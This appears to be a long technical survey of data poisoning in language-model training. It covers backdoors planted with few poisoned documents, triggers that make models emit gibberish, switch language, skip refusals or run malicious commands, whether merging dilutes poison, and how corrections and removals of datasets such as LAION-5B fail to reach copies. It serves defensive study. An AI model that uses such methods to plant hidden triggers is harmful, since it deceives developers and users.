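| Parameters | 0.001%, before | 0.01%, before | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.01%, after | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
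| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even one poisoned token in 100,000 had a visible effect, and at that rate the larger models shifted more. Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%. The remaining shifts of two or three points could easily be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each of three pairs.

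The poison in this table looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily detect. Plain text without conversation markers worked about as well before instruction tuning, adding 17 to 20 points at the 0.1% rate, but had no clear effect on the two largest models afterwards. The test measures only which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability, not how often the model would recommend Boeing in conversation.

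The larger models also trained on more poisoned tokens at the same poisoning rate, because Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter for every model. The 65-million-parameter model trained on roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and the 709-million-parameter model on about 284,000 at only 0.001%. Their shifts before instruction tuning were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in rate. This suggests that the amount of poison may matter more than its share of the data, though the pattern isn't exact. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model by 11.2 after about 520,000.

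### Whether merging dilutes the poison

Merging a poisoned dataset with clean data lowers the poison rate, which is the fraction of samples that are poisoned, but leaves the number of poisoned samples unchanged. The merge therefore reduces the harm only if the harm depends on the rate rather than the number.

Dataset A has 1,000,000 documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Dataset B consists of 400,000 documents taken from A, including 100 of the poisoned ones. Dataset C has 2,000,000 clean documents and shares none with A.

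| Dataset | Documents | Poisoned entries | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| B | 400,000 | 100 | 0.025% |
| C | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B and C merged | 3,400,000 | 350 | 0.0103% |
| Merged, without exact duplicates | 3,000,000 | 250 | 0.0083% |
| Random third of the previous row | 1,000,000 | about 83 | 0.0083% |

The plain merge has less than half of A's poison rate, but it has 100 more poisoned entries because 100 poisoned documents arrive twice, once directly from A and once through B. Removing exact duplicates deletes everything that came from B. The rate is then a third of A's, but all 250 poisoned documents remain. Merging more clean data would lower the rate further without removing any of them.

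Taking a random third of the merged dataset has the opposite effect, leaving the rate the same but cutting the expected number of poisoned documents to about 83. Adding C therefore reduces that number if the developer can train on only a million documents, but not if the developer trains on the whole merged dataset.

The duplicates in the plain merge may matter too. Nobody has tested this exact example, so it isn't clear whether repeating 100 documents has as much effect as adding 100 new ones. But models can evidently learn from repeated examples. The runs on rival companies had only 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each pair of rivals, so training must have repeated them many times to reach tens of thousands of poisoned tokens or more.

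### The finding that 250 documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset size.

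The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers then compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

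The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the attack was not clearly weaker. The attacks also began to work at similar stages of training, when the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

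Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. To save computing time, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point of its training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned samples largely determined success. However, the attack required more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into the same batches (the groups of samples a model processes before each adjustment), perhaps because the model has to be adjusted on poisoned samples a certain number of times.

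The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results apply well to a merge that shuffles the clean and poisoned samples together, but they may not hold when the clean data comes afterwards. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A developer who trains on A and then on C may therefore get a different result from one who merges them first.

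### Objections and later tests

The figure of 250 documents soon became better known than the conditions behind it. *Anthropic’s Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that four model sizes in a narrow range can't establish a universal constant, and that people will cite the figure out of context. The post is right about extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and the same figure may not apply to much larger models. But the objection doesn't undermine the result within the tested range, where extra runs with half and double the data also separated the effect of the amount of clean data from that of model size.

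Anthropic, the AI company that worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limited the finding in its summary to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The backdoor in the study made the model produce gibberish, which is a very simple behaviour. The researchers also measured it straight after the main training, without the instruction and safety training that a commercial model would go through.

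Teaching a model a harder behaviour took far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models that operate a computer through text commands to run a malicious command when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the original training data and measured the result after three further stages of clean training. A test prompt counted as a success if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

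The attack failed in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, so 250 is not a universal threshold. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts.

The same experiments leave it unclear how much the number of poisoned documents alone determines whether an attack succeeds. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The additional clean data may have weakened the poison, but the difference could also be chance, because Hu and colleagues ran each of these settings only once. When they ran the 4-billion-parameter model three times with the same trigger at a higher poison rate, the success rate varied from 3.8% to 20%.

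*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuning study with 161 runs, again found that whether poisoning succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

Given these studies, it is unwise to treat a low poison rate as a sign of safety. They also don't establish a single safe number of poisoned samples, since the number needed for an attack to work seems to depend on the behaviour and on the training that follows.

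### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make an attack work that would otherwise fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the answers that were plain lists, so none contained any German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's habits from unrelated output like this if both start from the same original model.

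After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, the original model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, produced a model that gave German answers to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for equally long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

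Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always comes with the same task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the German habit. It tends to link the habit to the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists. The clean lists involve the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers put this into a simple statistical model:

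L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here L is the share of the habit that appears when the trigger is present, P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume a is much smaller than c, and use 50 and 1,500 as example values.

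With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, these values give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/P) however much clean data is added, so a minimum amount of poison is necessary. In the experiments, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The formula describes the general pattern but doesn't account for some of the results. For example, a smaller model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

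The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 questions labeled as coming from a user named Michael and answered with outdated bird names. The model then wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 questions from other users, answered with current bird names, that share rose to 71.9%.

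So testing each dataset separately may not predict how a model trained on the merged data will behave. A model trained on A alone could seem harmless even though one trained on A and C has a backdoor. This is most likely when C has nearly the same task and format as A but lacks the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

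They tested the effect only in fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models, so it may not occur when developers train a large model from scratch. The effect also weakened again when the poisoned data was so diluted that an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The merged dataset in the example with A, B and C has one poisoned document in 12,000, a far lower share than the one in about 200 that was enough in the experiment with number lists.

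### Damage that does follow the rate

Dilution works better against poison that simply lowers a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupted. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, where a higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

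Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

In this formula, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with model size and during training, so no single exponent a fits every case. But for any positive a, lowering the poison rate lowers the damage. Cutting the rate to a third, as in the merge of A, B and C, would cut the damage to a third if a were 1, and to a ninth if a were 2.

Halder and colleagues would expect an exponent of 2 from a smooth mathematical model. A little poison moves the trained model a distance proportional to ε, and near the best possible setting, the quality loss grows with the square of that distance, and therefore of ε. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they suggest that rare but informative examples may be responsible, because a training process that learns more from such examples also gives poison more influence.

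These experiments used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and the law may not hold at rates as low as 0.01%. The contrast between the two kinds of harm still makes sense, because general damage comes from many bad samples that each shift the whole model slightly, and clean samples counteract those shifts. A backdoor depends on an input that clean samples rarely contain, so training on them does little to remove it.

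### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, tries to spread poisoned material through many websites by offering it to site owners to serve from their own pages. In a reuse graph, this is one source with arrows to many sites. Crawlers may then collect the material from those sites into one dataset.

No one seems to have published a measurement of its effect on a trained model. The 0.13% from HalfLife doesn't apply, because a site owner controls the whole page and doesn't have to rely on a comment form, though the pages would still have to pass the dataset makers' filters. The backdoor results don't transfer directly either. In those experiments, every poisoned document taught the same response to the same trigger. Varied bad material would be more likely to lower a model's general quality, which probably requires poisoning a much larger share of the data.

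Having many participating sites also doesn't guarantee many poisoned documents. If a thousand sites serve the same page, removing exact duplicates leaves one copy, though it removes none when each site serves a different version.

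## Why correcting one copy leaves the others wrong

When a maintainer deletes poisoned documents from a dataset, copies and derivatives that other people made earlier still contain them. To correct one of those versions, its holder has to hear about the deletion, find the affected samples in their own files, and decide to delete or replace them.

In the earlier example, dataset A had 1,000,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned. Dataset B consisted of 400,000 documents from A, including 100 of the poisoned ones. Suppose A's maintainer deletes all 250, B's maintainer never hears about it, and someone later merges the two datasets.

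| Dataset | Documents | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| A after cleaning | 999,750 | 0 |
| B, unchanged | 400,000 | 100 |
| A and B merged | 1,399,750 | 100 |
| Merged, without exact duplicates | 999,850 | 100 |

Merging A and B brings back the 100 poisoned documents, even if exact duplicates are removed. Deduplication deletes a document from B only if A has the same one, and A no longer has the poisoned ones. It therefore removes the 399,900 clean documents that B shares with A and keeps only the 100 poisoned ones.

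The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. But if a second uncleaned derivative contains the other 150, merging it too brings back all 250. Whoever does the merge could avoid the problem by deleting from B whatever A's maintainer deleted from A. That requires a removal list, a published record of the samples every holder should delete.

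### Corrections that never enter the dataset

The European Union corrects errors in its laws by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaving the original text as it was. Anyone who collects only the original texts gets the errors without the corrections. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) measured the effect on EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU laws for training language models. The dataset still had the uncorrected text for 1,989 (95.5%) of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could test. A search of 337,204 documents in the dataset found no corrigenda.

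In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable kind, leaves 20. For instance, the French text of one directive sets the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year, and the corrected text sets it at two. The 95.5% figure depends on a search rule that Gracia revised after the first version failed its accuracy check, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying.

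Other websites have copied the errors too. At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors appear uncorrected in FineWeb-2, a multilingual dataset of web pages, and Gracia confirmed 113 of them on pages outside the EU's websites. If the EU replaced its original texts, those pages would still have the old wording, and a new crawl would collect it again.

### Holders who don't hear about a correction

Publishing a correction doesn't notify the people who already have the data. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people share medical image datasets, describes LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans whose website marks errors and updated labels in red type. Someone who downloaded the scans earlier would have to go back to the page and notice the red text.

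Scientific journals do better, because a public database lists the papers they have retracted. Even so, Gracia estimates that about 12,200 retracted papers are in peS2o, a dataset of scientific papers for training language models. The journals had retracted all of them before December 2022, and peS2o came out in 2023. In 79% of the cases Gracia checked, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction.

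Withdrawing a whole dataset can leave users with even less information. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million photographs of faces. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it was supposed to contain only celebrities but also included people who simply needed an online presence. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". That year, the makers of DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, also withdrew their dataset after criticism of how they had recorded people. One of them apologised for breaking the rules on research with human subjects, but not through the dataset's official channels.

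Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) report in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the MS-Celeb-1M website afterwards had only filler text and the DukeMTMC address returned an error. They suggest that users may not have realised they were supposed to stop using the data. The official copies of the licences disappeared along with the pages. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistribution, but anyone who found the photographs elsewhere could no longer read those terms on the official site.

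A maintainer usually can't notify everyone who holds the data, because nobody has a list of them. Peng and colleagues know of no systematic way to find all of a dataset's derivatives, and they kept coming across ones they hadn't known about while reading papers.

*BabelFake* (2026), which presents a dataset of faked videos in several languages, describes a way to handle this. Only approved researchers will get the data, and the maintainers will record who they are. If a participant withdraws, the maintainers will notify every recipient. The data-use agreement requires recipients to delete that person's recordings, which they can identify by participant number. *BabelFake* acknowledges that nobody can recall copies already sent out. A notice would also miss anyone who got the data from a recipient who broke the agreement, and the method wouldn't work for a dataset that anyone can download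 anonymously.

### Samples that holders can't find

Someone who has a copy of a dataset and hears about a correction may still be unable to apply it. The ISIC archive contains photographs of skin lesions for research on diagnosing melanoma, and its organisers published a new selection for each of several competitions between 2016 and 2020. The original datasets take up 38 gigabytes. By May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had found 640 datasets related to ISIC on Kaggle and another 27 on Hugging Face. The Kaggle datasets totalled 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times the size of the originals.

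Some uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions. Several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, were missing either the original source or a licence. If the archive corrected a diagnosis, its staff could search Kaggle for "ISIC" but would miss any version that didn't mention the name. Cropping also changes an image's cryptographic hash, so a user with cropped images couldn't use the hash to find the affected one.

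Dataset names on these platforms can also be misleading. One Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contains heart scans, apparently because its uploader confused ACDC, a cardiac dataset, with ACDC-LungHP, a lung dataset. A copy of another skin dataset, PAD-UFES-20, includes some ISIC images without indicating this in its name, so a correction to ISIC might apply to it too.

Re-uploaded medical images often lose their patient IDs as well. Without them, a researcher can easily put one photograph of a patient in the training data and another in the test data, and a model that recognises the patient then looks better at diagnosis than it is. Six of the ten original medical datasets in the study clearly gave a patient ID for each case. Users often have to download an entire re-upload to learn whether it kept the IDs.

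*Copycats* documents duplication and missing information that would make it hard to find out how many of the 640 datasets contain errors someone has corrected elsewhere. It doesn't document wrong samples, so it doesn't give that number.

Matching can fail even when nobody has altered the data. Gracia had the right act in the dataset for 2,960 of the corrections to EU law, but the search distinguished the wrong wording from the corrected wording in only 70% of those cases.

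### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Some people keep using datasets after their creators have withdrawn them. Peng and colleagues read roughly a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their known derivatives, and checked where the data was still available.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No remaining source found |
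| Derivatives still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Papers from 2020 in the sample that used the data | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was representative, roughly 270 papers used MS-Celeb-1M data in 2020 and 370 used DukeMTMC data. Some of that research may have begun before the withdrawals, but the counts leave out papers that used unknown derivatives and any use outside published research.

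Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC anywhere after it was removed, but the removal made little difference because most researchers were using derivatives. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues counted 135 papers that had used the data after its removal, at least 116 of which had used a derivative. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for testing whether a program can recognise the same person on different cameras. Researchers probably keep using it partly because, without a standard test, they can't compare a new method directly with published results.

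Some of these users knew about the withdrawal. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) discusses Microsoft's removal of MS-Celeb-1M and then uses a cleaned version that a group at Imperial College London still offered. The study examined how being in the training data affects a person's chance of being identified, which required a large, realistic dataset. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that if every copy of a harmful dataset disappears, nobody can examine what went into the systems built with it.

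The withdrawal of Tiny Images is also well known, although Peng and colleagues did not count later uses of the dataset. It had 80 million images, each 32 by 32 pixels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that Prabhu and Birhane found categories named with racist and misogynistic slurs, as well as pornographic images of people who had not consented. The makers withdrew the whole dataset instead of correcting it, partly because there were too many images to inspect and they were too small for people to recognise easily.

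CIFAR-10, one of the most cited image datasets, is a subset of Tiny Images that other researchers relabelled. Its ten categories are ordinary animals and vehicles, so it doesn't have the offensive labels that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Deleting every derivative of a withdrawn dataset would therefore remove some data that doesn't have the fault, so someone has to check each derivative for it.

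Nobody seems to have repeated Peng and colleagues' count, so it isn't clear whether the use of withdrawn data has become less common, but it hasn't stopped. *How Private is Private?* (October 2026) takes some of its test images from MS1MV2, a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, seven years after Microsoft took the original down. It also uses MegaFace, which its makers withdrew when the related competition ended, according to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023).

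*How Private is Private?* acknowledges the criticism of MS-Celeb-1M and distributes only scripts and file names, leaving users to get the images from the original providers. Microsoft no longer offers the photographs, so those users will have to get them from someone who still distributes a derivative of the dataset.

### The LAION-5B case

The correction of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses, is the best-documented attempt to fix a large dataset that many people already had. LAION, the non-profit that publishes the list, had collected links to illegal images along with its other links from the public web. This was contamination rather than poisoning, as there is no sign that anyone put the images there to influence a model.

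In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel found it by comparing hashes with those of known material and by using image classifiers to find further candidates. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed about a third. LAION reports 1,008 confirmed links.

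LAION announced on 19 December that it was temporarily taking down its datasets (LAION, 2023). It also removed every derivative it knew of, and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links from them. Even a dataset's maintainer may learn of a problem late. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

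To find the links, LAION obtained hashes of known illegal images from two child-protection organisations, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and 14 million from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Thiel sent another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes of the images in its own dataset, which it had computed in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues' study, to protect against poisoning. Because it had stored those hashes, LAION could identify illegal images without opening suspect links or downloading the images. It matched the images partly by MD5, whose weakness matters little here because a false match would remove only one harmless entry.

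| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the three | | 2,861 |
| Total that LAION reports | | 2,236 |

LAION gives the sum of the three counts as 2,236, but they add up to 2,861, and it doesn't explain the difference of 625. The likely reason is that some links matched more than one list. LAION mentions that Stanford had used the same Canadian data, so Thiel's hashes probably included many that the Canadian centre also supplied. If so, more than half of the centre's 1,129 matches were also among Thiel's.

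The original dataset could have contained more than 2,236 links to illegal images. LAION calls that number a strict upper bound on the links to suspected material known to its partners, and estimates that more than half of them no longer worked. But exact hashes match only identical files, and at least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records. If those hashes came from images that Stanford downloaded through the dataset, the files had probably changed since LAION computed its own hashes, and the matching would have missed them.

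LAION released the corrected list as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. LAION had also removed links that matched any of 399 links Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children.

### Deleting more than the illegal links

People with old copies still needed to know what to delete. A list of the 2,236 addresses to remove would also have been a guide to illegal images, so LAION left out many more entries instead. Re-LAION-5B-research, the less strict of two versions, omits about 65 million entries that had both a high score from an automatic safety classifier and suspicious words in the caption.

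The holder of an old copy can compare its addresses with those in the new release and delete every entry that the new release lacks, along with any image downloaded from that address. The 65 million deleted entries include the 2,236 links, but nothing distinguishes those links from the rest, and an entry picked at random would be one of them about once in 29,000 tries. The extra deletions probably also remove some of the illegal images that hash matching missed.

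LAION says that removing 65 million entries cut the dataset by about 1%, but more appear to be missing, based on its own totals. Its 2023 notice lists more than 5.85 billion entries in the original dataset. Subtracting 65 million would leave about 5.79 billion, but LAION lists 5.53 billion in the new release.

The stricter version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, also leaves out most other explicit images and should have lost 176 million entries. The row counts on LAION's page for this version's three parts add up to about 5.35 billion, half a billion fewer than the original. The announcement doesn't account for either gap. A holder who follows the instructions may therefore delete several times more harmless data than the stated percentages imply.

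The method also requires the old addresses. The holder of a derivative that contains only resized images has nothing to compare with the new list and would have to recognise the images in some other way. Deleting entries also does not affect models already trained on them.

No one seems to have counted how many holders cleaned or deleted their copies. Some clearly did not do so promptly. Hugging Face has replaced one user-uploaded copy with the notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, and it blocked at least one more in the same way. Both notices direct readers to the cleaned release, so these copies probably stayed online until it came out, at least eight months after LAION withdrew the original. Hugging Face cannot block copies that people hold privately.

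Some newer projects use the cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, built its dataset from Re-LAION-5B. LAION's page showed 1,781 downloads in a month for the English part of the stricter version, and a separate listing showed 12,100, apparently for a different month. But these figures are weak evidence about the old copies, because someone can download the new list without deleting an old copy, and one person can download it many times.

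### One name for several contents

After a partial correction, people can use the same name for different data. One laboratory may train on the original LAION-5B and another on an old copy after deleting 65 million entries or more, and both may write that they used LAION-5B. If one model performs better, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the data.

Papers often don't include enough detail to identify the dataset they used. Peng and colleagues tried to work this out in 446 cases. They failed in 42 and had difficulty in about 50 more. None of the 38 datasets they looked up had a permanent identifier such as a DOI, the kind of code journals give to articles, and five had no name.

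Someone who knows that the maintainer cleaned dataset A may also trust any file called A, including an uncorrected copy that a colleague downloaded the year before.

LAION reduced this risk by giving the corrected list a new name, but the change seems to have created a different confusion on Hugging Face. The page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B-research-safe includes an edit to the description that a user, Jasaf76 (2022), proposed in *Update README.md* two years before the release, so LAION appears to have renamed its old page and replaced the files. The platform's list of models trained on the cleaned data includes IDEFICS-80b-instruct, which came out in 2023, before the cleaned data existed. Anyone who relied on that list to check which models had avoided the contaminated version would be wrong about IDEFICS-80b-instruct.

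## Checking whether two copies are identical

Two laboratories that both train on "LAION-5B" can check whether they have the same data by comparing cryptographic hashes of their copies. A single hash of the whole dataset shows only whether the copies match. As Ali and Cassioli (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, it can't distinguish one flipped label from a much larger change. To find the difference, the laboratories need hashes of smaller pieces.

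### Comparing manifests

A manifest is a list with one hash for each file or record, usually next to its name or ID number. If an entry has the same hash in both manifests, the copies match on that entry. If the hashes differ, the entry has changed in at least one copy. An entry that appears in only one manifest may have been lost from one copy or added to the other, and the comparison can't show which. A renamed file looks like one missing entry and one added entry with the same hash.

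A hash detects changes only to the data it covers. If a manifest covers the image files but not the labels, someone can flip a label without changing any hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with sound recordings, avoids this problem by computing a single hash for each record from the sample's ID, its label and the hashes of its files.

Manifests can be large. One user's copy of PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, has an 8.28 MB manifest (Hugging Face's *ptb-xl / SHA256SUMS.txt*). At about 100 characters a line, that is enough to list about 80,000 files. LAION-5B has about 5.8 billion entries, so a manifest with a 32-byte SHA-256 hash for each would be 186 GB.

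### Hash trees

With a hash tree, or Merkle tree, two holders can find their differences by exchanging a small part of their manifests. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) traces the idea to a signature scheme that Merkle published in 1987. For a dataset of eight records, each holder builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives H1 to H8.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78.
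3. Do the same again, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. Hash those two together to get a single hash, the root.

Suppose record 6 differs between the two copies. Then H6, H56, H5678 and the root differ, and all the other hashes match. The holders compare the roots first and go down only where the hashes differ.

| Step | Hashes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | Different |
| 2 | H1234 and H5678 | Only H5678 differs |
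| 3 | H56 and H78 | Only H56 differs |
| 4 | H5 and H6 | Only H6 differs |

This takes seven comparisons, only one fewer than comparing all eight record hashes. But finding one altered record among a million would take only 41, because each step down halves the number of records left to search.

If d of n records differ between two copies, at most d hashes differ at each level of their hash trees, and each has two hashes below it to compare. Each tree has about log₂ n levels below the root, so about 2d log₂ n comparisons are enough. Suppose one holder of LAION-5B had blanked out only the 2,236 links that LAION matched to illegal images. With 5.8 billion entries, the tree has 33 levels below the root, and the formula gives 2 × 2,236 × 33, or 147,576 comparisons. The maximum is actually nearer 102,000, because the top dozen of those levels contain fewer than 4,472 hashes each. At 32 bytes a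 hash, one holder would have to send the other about 3.3 MB.

The saving shrinks as the number of differences grows. If the copies differed in 65 million entries, the number LAION says it removed, their holders might need about a billion comparisons and 33 GB of data.

A hash tree can also prove that a particular document was in a dataset, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. The owner publishes the root and later reveals one neighbouring hash for each level. For record 6, those are H5, H78 and H1234. Anyone who has the record can hash it and combine the result with those three hashes to recompute the root. For 5.8 billion records, the proof would be about a kilobyte. A maintainer could use such a proof to show that a poisoned page was in an old release without sharing the release.

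### Set reconciliation

The work needed to search a hash tree still depends on the size of the dataset, and the holders have to wait for each other's answer at every level. Set reconciliation avoids both problems. The holders treat each copy as an unordered set of items of equal length, such as the hashes of its records, and exchange an amount of data proportional to the number of differences.

*Set Reconciliation with Nearly Optimal Communication Complexity* (Minsky, Trachtenberg and Zippel, 2004) begins with the easiest case, in which Alice's copy has one item that Bob's lacks. Each of them combines all their items using exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so combining a number with itself gives zero. Alice sends her result to Bob, and when he combines it with his own, the items they share cancel out, leaving the one he lacks.

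With several differences, this would give only a jumble of the missing items. Minsky and colleagues therefore represent each set as a polynomial that equals zero at every item in the set. In their example, Alice has the numbers 1, 2, 9, 12 and 33, and Bob has 1, 2, 9, 10, 12 and 28. Dividing Alice's polynomial by Bob's cancels the four shared numbers and leaves

(Z − 33) / ((Z − 10)(Z − 28))

The top of the short fraction is zero at the number only Alice has, and the bottom is zero at the two numbers only Bob has. Sending a whole polynomial would take as much data as sending the set, so Alice sends only her polynomial's values at a few agreed points. Bob divides these by his own polynomial's values at the same points and solves a system of equations to recover the fraction.

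Alice sends (b + 1)m + b bits, where b is the length of an item in bits and m is an upper limit on the number of differences, which the holders agree on beforehand. In the example, the items are 6-bit numbers and the limit is five, so she sends 41 bits, more than the 30 needed to send her whole set. But if Bob had deleted 2,236 entries from his copy of LAION-5B, Alice would need to send only 72 kB, using 256-bit hashes and a limit of 2,236.

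The drawback is the amount of computation. Each holder would have to do about 13 trillion multiplications to get the values, and the time Bob needs to solve the equations grows with the cube of m. Hofmeier and Karayel (2025), in *Set Reconciliation*, formally verified the algorithm and reduced the data it sends a little further.

*Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (Goodrich and Mitzenmacher, 2011) introduced a table that needs far less computation but more data. Each cell holds a count of the items assigned to it and the XOR of those items. Suppose Alice has records 2, 9, 13 and 20, Bob has 2, 7 and 13, and an agreed hash function assigns each record to two of four cells.

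| Cell | Records assigned to it | Alice (count, XOR) | Bob (count, XOR) | Alice minus Bob (count, XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9 | 2, 11 | 1, 2 | 1, 9 |
| 2 | 9, 13, 20 | 3, 16 | 1, 13 | 2, 29 |
| 3 | 2, 7, 20 | 2, 22 | 2, 5 | 0, 19 |
| 4 | 7, 13 | 1, 13 | 2, 10 | −1, 7 |

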